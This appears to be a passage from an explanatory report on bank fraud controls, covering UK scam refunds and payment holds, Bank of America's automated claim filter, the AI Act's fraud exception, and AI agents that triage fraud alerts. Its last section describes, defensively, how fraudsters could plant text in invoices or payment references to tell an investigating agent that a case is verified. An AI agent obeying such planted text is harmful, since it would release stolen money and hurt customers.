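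The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned Frontier Economics to review the first year of its own rule. *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the value of scams was about 21% lower than in 2023, equivalent to £73 million a year. The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no control group. But the fall was largest at firms that had had the most fraud, as one would expect if the rule was working. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, claims handling and administration, leaving a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Frontier considers this estimate conservative because fraud would probably have grown without the rule.

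However, the net benefit leaves out the cost to honest customers. Firms told Frontier Economics that they had added warnings, questions, delays and freezes, and one said it had frozen more payments than ever before. But they supplied no comparable figures on how many payments they held or how many of those were legitimate. If each wrongful delay costs £100, between 170,000 and 290,000 extra ones a year would cancel the benefit. The true number could be much lower or higher. Delays can be especially harmful to businesses, since one held payment may contain a whole company's wages.

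Some fraud may also have moved elsewhere. Annual losses from international scams, which the rule doesn't cover, rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. The consultants couldn't say how much of this increase the rule caused. The PSR accepts that criminals are adapting.

Victims get more of their money back under the rule. PSR (2026) reports that firms refunded 88% of losses, or £316 million, in the 18 months to March 2026, and rejected only 3% of claims for customer carelessness. Frontier Economics gives a lower figure of 65%, up from 54% before the rule. This includes losses the rule doesn't cover, such as payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, so it is closer to what victims as a whole experience.

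### How long a British bank may hold a payment

Banks also asked for more time to investigate, which British law has allowed since 30 October 2024. The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains the conditions, which cover customer-initiated sterling transfers within the UK but not card payments that go through a shop.

Suppose a customer orders a transfer on a Monday. The bank has until the end of Tuesday to establish reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer. If it does, it may hold the payment until the end of Friday, the fourth business day after the order. It may use that time only to find out whether it should make the payment, for example by contacting the customer, the police or the receiving bank. Once it is satisfied that it should, it must pay, so a policy of holding every suspicious payment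 until Friday would break the rule.

The bank also has to tell the customer by the end of Tuesday that it has delayed the payment, why it did so, and what it needs from them. It must not tell them if doing so would be unlawful tipping off, or if it now suspects the customer too. A bank that never gives any customer a reason is probably applying these exceptions too widely.

"Reasonable grounds" means more than speculation, and an unusual payment is only a reason to ask questions. The FCA sets no percentage threshold. With C at £20 and L at £500, the cost formula justifies blocking a payment with a 5% chance of fraud, but 19 out of 20 such payments are honest, and a 5% score is hardly grounds for suspicion. To rely on the longer hold, the bank needs facts as well as a score. For example, it might record that the payee's account is a week old and that the customer was on a phone call while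 typing in the details.

A bank that delays a payment in this way must cover any interest and charges that result directly, even if it eventually refuses the payment. For example, if the delay makes a customer's credit card payment late, the bank pays the late fee. It doesn't have to compensate for wider losses, such as a missed investment or, presumably, a house that went to another buyer. The law therefore shifts part of C to the bank, but not the largest part.

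The FCA also expects firms to record the grounds for each delay, its length, the value of the payment, whether it went ahead, and whether the customer was vulnerable. If firms recorded these in the same format, a future review could estimate how much the delays harmed honest customers. The FCA thinks firms will probably also need staff whom customers can reach immediately, by phone or in a branch.

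### Blocked payments and missing outcomes

A bank may never find out whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent, just as a lender can't see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Some customers call to say that the payment was theirs, but the lack of a call doesn't prove fraud, because an honest customer may just use another card.

If the bank labels a blocked payment as fraud whenever the customer doesn't respond, its mistakes become self-confirming. Suppose a rule blocks all payments to a new furniture shop and none of the customers respond. The bank then records every payment to that shop as fraud, and the next model learns to block the shop too. The bank's reported accuracy may even improve. If the bank instead drops blocked payments from the data, the next model learns nothing about the cases the bank found most suspicious.

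As in lending, the remedy is for the bank to release a small random share of the payments it would otherwise block. If the bank in the earlier example would block all 5,795 payments, it might release 1%, or 58 a day. About eight of those would be fraudulent and together cost £4,000. In a month it would release about 1,740, enough to estimate the share of blocked payments that are fraudulent to within about two percentage points. When it trains the next model, it counts each released payment 100 times, because each represents 100 that it would have blocked.

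Releasing payments at random for a month costs about £120,000 in fraud but spares 1,500 honest customers a wrongful block. If C, the cost of one wrongful block, is £20, avoiding those blocks saves £30,000 and the experiment has a net cost of about £90,000. If C is £100, avoiding them saves £150,000 and the experiment has a net saving of about £30,000, which means the bank is blocking too many payments.

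The bank could release payments with different probabilities, such as 5% for those just above the threshold and 0.1% for the most suspicious, then weight each released payment by the inverse of its probability. It should exclude large payments and any case with specific evidence of fraud, such as a card that the customer has reported stolen. It should also refund every loss from the experiment without argument. If the bank suspects a scam against a pensioner, phoning the customer is a better way to find out than risking their savings by releasing the payment.

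Even when a bank releases a payment, it takes time to learn whether it was fraudulent, and a payment that looks legitimate after 30 days may not be. About 15% of British APP scams take more than six months to come to light, according to an estimate used by Frontier Economics. Investment scams are slow to surface because the victim believes the money is growing.

### Bank of America's fraud filter

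In 2020 Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for 12 US states onto prepaid cards. The pandemic had put millions of people out of work, and criminals were stealing from the benefit system. Many cardholders reported withdrawals they had not made. US law requires a bank to investigate such a claim in good faith before rejecting it. Until September, the bank's staff might compare the withdrawal's location with the customer's address, look at footage from the cash machine, or contact the customer.

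Claims surged over the summer of 2020, and on 28 September the bank began running them through an automated filter with three indicators. If a claim matched any indicator, the software rejected it and the bank froze the cardholder's account. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) covers the effects of this filter. The bank agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

The bank knew, or should have known, that the filter would make mistakes. An internal presentation that month said that identifying fraud would require a detailed review of specific accounts, "which given the volume, is unmanageable". The CFPB's announcement, *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million*, called the indicators "a simple set of flags" and said they set a low bar for a freeze.

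People with frozen accounts could not access the benefits they already had, and the bank would not accept new payments for them. Some waited months. Late fees piled up, and some people lost their homes or cars.

Getting an account released was harder still. In California, Bank of America generally told people to prove their identity to the state employment agency. The agency had about 1,400 staff for 6.7 million calls a week, and in August 2020 it resolved 1% of the calls it received. The bank was in constant contact with the agency that summer but did not mention its plan to freeze accounts. It also left the freeze out of its rejection letters, and some call-centre staff told customers that the state had ordered it. Until March 2021, people could avoid the agency only if their complaint reached the bank's executives through a politician, a lawyer or the press.

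The bank twice had evidence that could have shown how often the filter was wrong. Shortly after the launch, it ran the filter on old Californian claims, and the filter rejected more than 11,000 that the bank had already investigated and paid. This disagreement with the investigators was a good reason to doubt the filter, but the bank took the money back from the customers. From 4 October to 2 December, a fault left flagged accounts unfrozen, which was an accidental version of the random release described above. The bank could have studied how those cardholders used their accounts, but when it found the fault, it froze most of the accounts.

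In March 2021 the bank replaced freezes with blocks, which customers could lift by proving their identity to the bank itself. This was a large improvement that didn't require a better filter. But the software kept rejecting claims automatically until 8 June. By then it had rejected about 188,000 claims from people the CFPB counts as wrongly treated. The order doesn't include the number of correct rejections, so readers can't calculate the filter's overall error rate from it.

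The CFPB fined the bank $100 million. The OCC (2022) fined it another $125 million and criticised its risk management and internal controls. Both regulators ordered the bank to compensate customers for the harm as well as the missing money. On these benefit cards, the bank may no longer reject a claim or freeze an account solely because of an automated filter.

The incentives resemble those in the threshold formula. The bank had to refund the money if it accepted a claim, but the cardholder bore the loss if it wrongly rejected one, and the freeze cost the bank little until regulators intervened. The bank also let its software freeze accounts far faster than anyone could lift the freezes. Before launching such a system, a bank should calculate how many freezes its staff can lift in a day and have the run-time check stop new ones when the queue exceeds that number, except where money is visibly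 leaving the account.

### The fraud exception in the EU's AI Act

A European bank could build a similar filter without triggering the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, because the Act's credit-scoring rule has an exception for fraud detection. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the exception applies only to software whose main purpose is detecting fraud. A typical example is a tool that spots forged identity documents or altered payslips in loan applications.

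Software that only blocks payments or freezes accounts hardly needs the exception, because it doesn't judge whether anyone can repay a loan and so the credit-scoring rule doesn't cover it. The Act therefore puts heavier duties on a system that refuses someone a £500 loan than on one that blocks the same person's access to their wages. Banks have to change fraud software quickly, and a slow approval process would help criminals. That is a reason for lighter rules on updating detection models, but not for giving less protection to people whose accounts are frozen. They may still have rights under data protection law, since a freeze can affect someone as seriously as a refused loan.

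The draft also leaves a loophole for lenders, because a fraud tool stays outside the high-risk category even if the lender uses its output to assess creditworthiness. For example, a tool might flag applicants with short credit histories as possible impostors. If the lender refuses them, the tool has worked much like a credit score. A supervisor could test for this by checking whether the fraud score predicts defaults among flagged applicants who proved to be genuine. If it does, but is poor at finding forgeries, it is functioning as a credit score.

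The fraud exception does not cover anti-money-laundering software, but the *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* still place such software outside the high-risk category unless the bank also uses it to assess creditworthiness. The rule for life and health insurance has no fraud exception. If an insurer's pricing software includes a fraud feature, that feature is high-risk along with the rest of the software unless it is a separate system.

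### Agents that investigate alerts

An investigating agent does work that an analyst would otherwise do after an alarm. It might look up how old the payee's account is, check whether the customer has recently changed phones, read earlier complaints, and write a summary with a recommendation. Such an agent is attractive to a bank whose team can read only 17% of its alarms.

Banks have published little about how well such agents judge cases. The Financial Stability Board reports that some medium-sized and large firms use generative AI to combine information and draft reports in financial crime investigations. It cites "significant time savings" but gives no figures. The Board's best-measured example, the agent that proposes card fraud rules, doesn't show whether agents can investigate individual alarms. Another bank in the Board's report uses AI to compare the backgrounds of customers' identity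 photos in seconds, because criminals sometimes open many accounts from the same room. Residents of a hostel or student hall may also have matching backgrounds, so the share of false matches matters, but the report doesn't give it.

To see what a bank would need to measure, suppose an agent examines all 5,795 alarms, clears 90% of the false ones and wrongly clears 5% of the true ones.

| | Before the agent | After the agent |
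|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 4,995 | 499 |
| True alarms | 800 | 760 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 14% | 60% |
| Share that a team of 1,000 checks a day can read | 17% | 79% |

The agent lets 40 frauds through, which costs £20,000 a day. If the bank would otherwise have blocked every payment, it also spares about 4,500 honest customers, which is worth £90,000 with C at £20. The agent would still break even if it wrongly cleared about 22% of true alarms, far more than in the example.

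That margin may shrink, because fraudsters will look for stories the agent accepts. They also write some of the evidence it reads, so an invoice or a payment reference could contain text that instructs the agent to treat the case as already verified. An agent should therefore clear an alarm only on facts from the bank's own records, such as past payments to the same account. It can use text from customers or payees as a reason to refer a case to an analyst, but never to release the money.

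The bank can test the agent on old alarms with known outcomes, then on payments the bank releases at random, where neither the agent nor the analysts have influenced the result. The bank should report wrongly cleared frauds separately from time saved, because an agent that clears everything would look best if the bank reported only the number of alarms closed per hour.

At first the bank might let the agent release small payments and leave account freezes to analysts. A customer whose payment was wrongly flagged then waits seconds instead of hours. If a payment looks fraudulent, the agent can hold it and send the evidence to an analyst, who can phone the customer before freezing the account.
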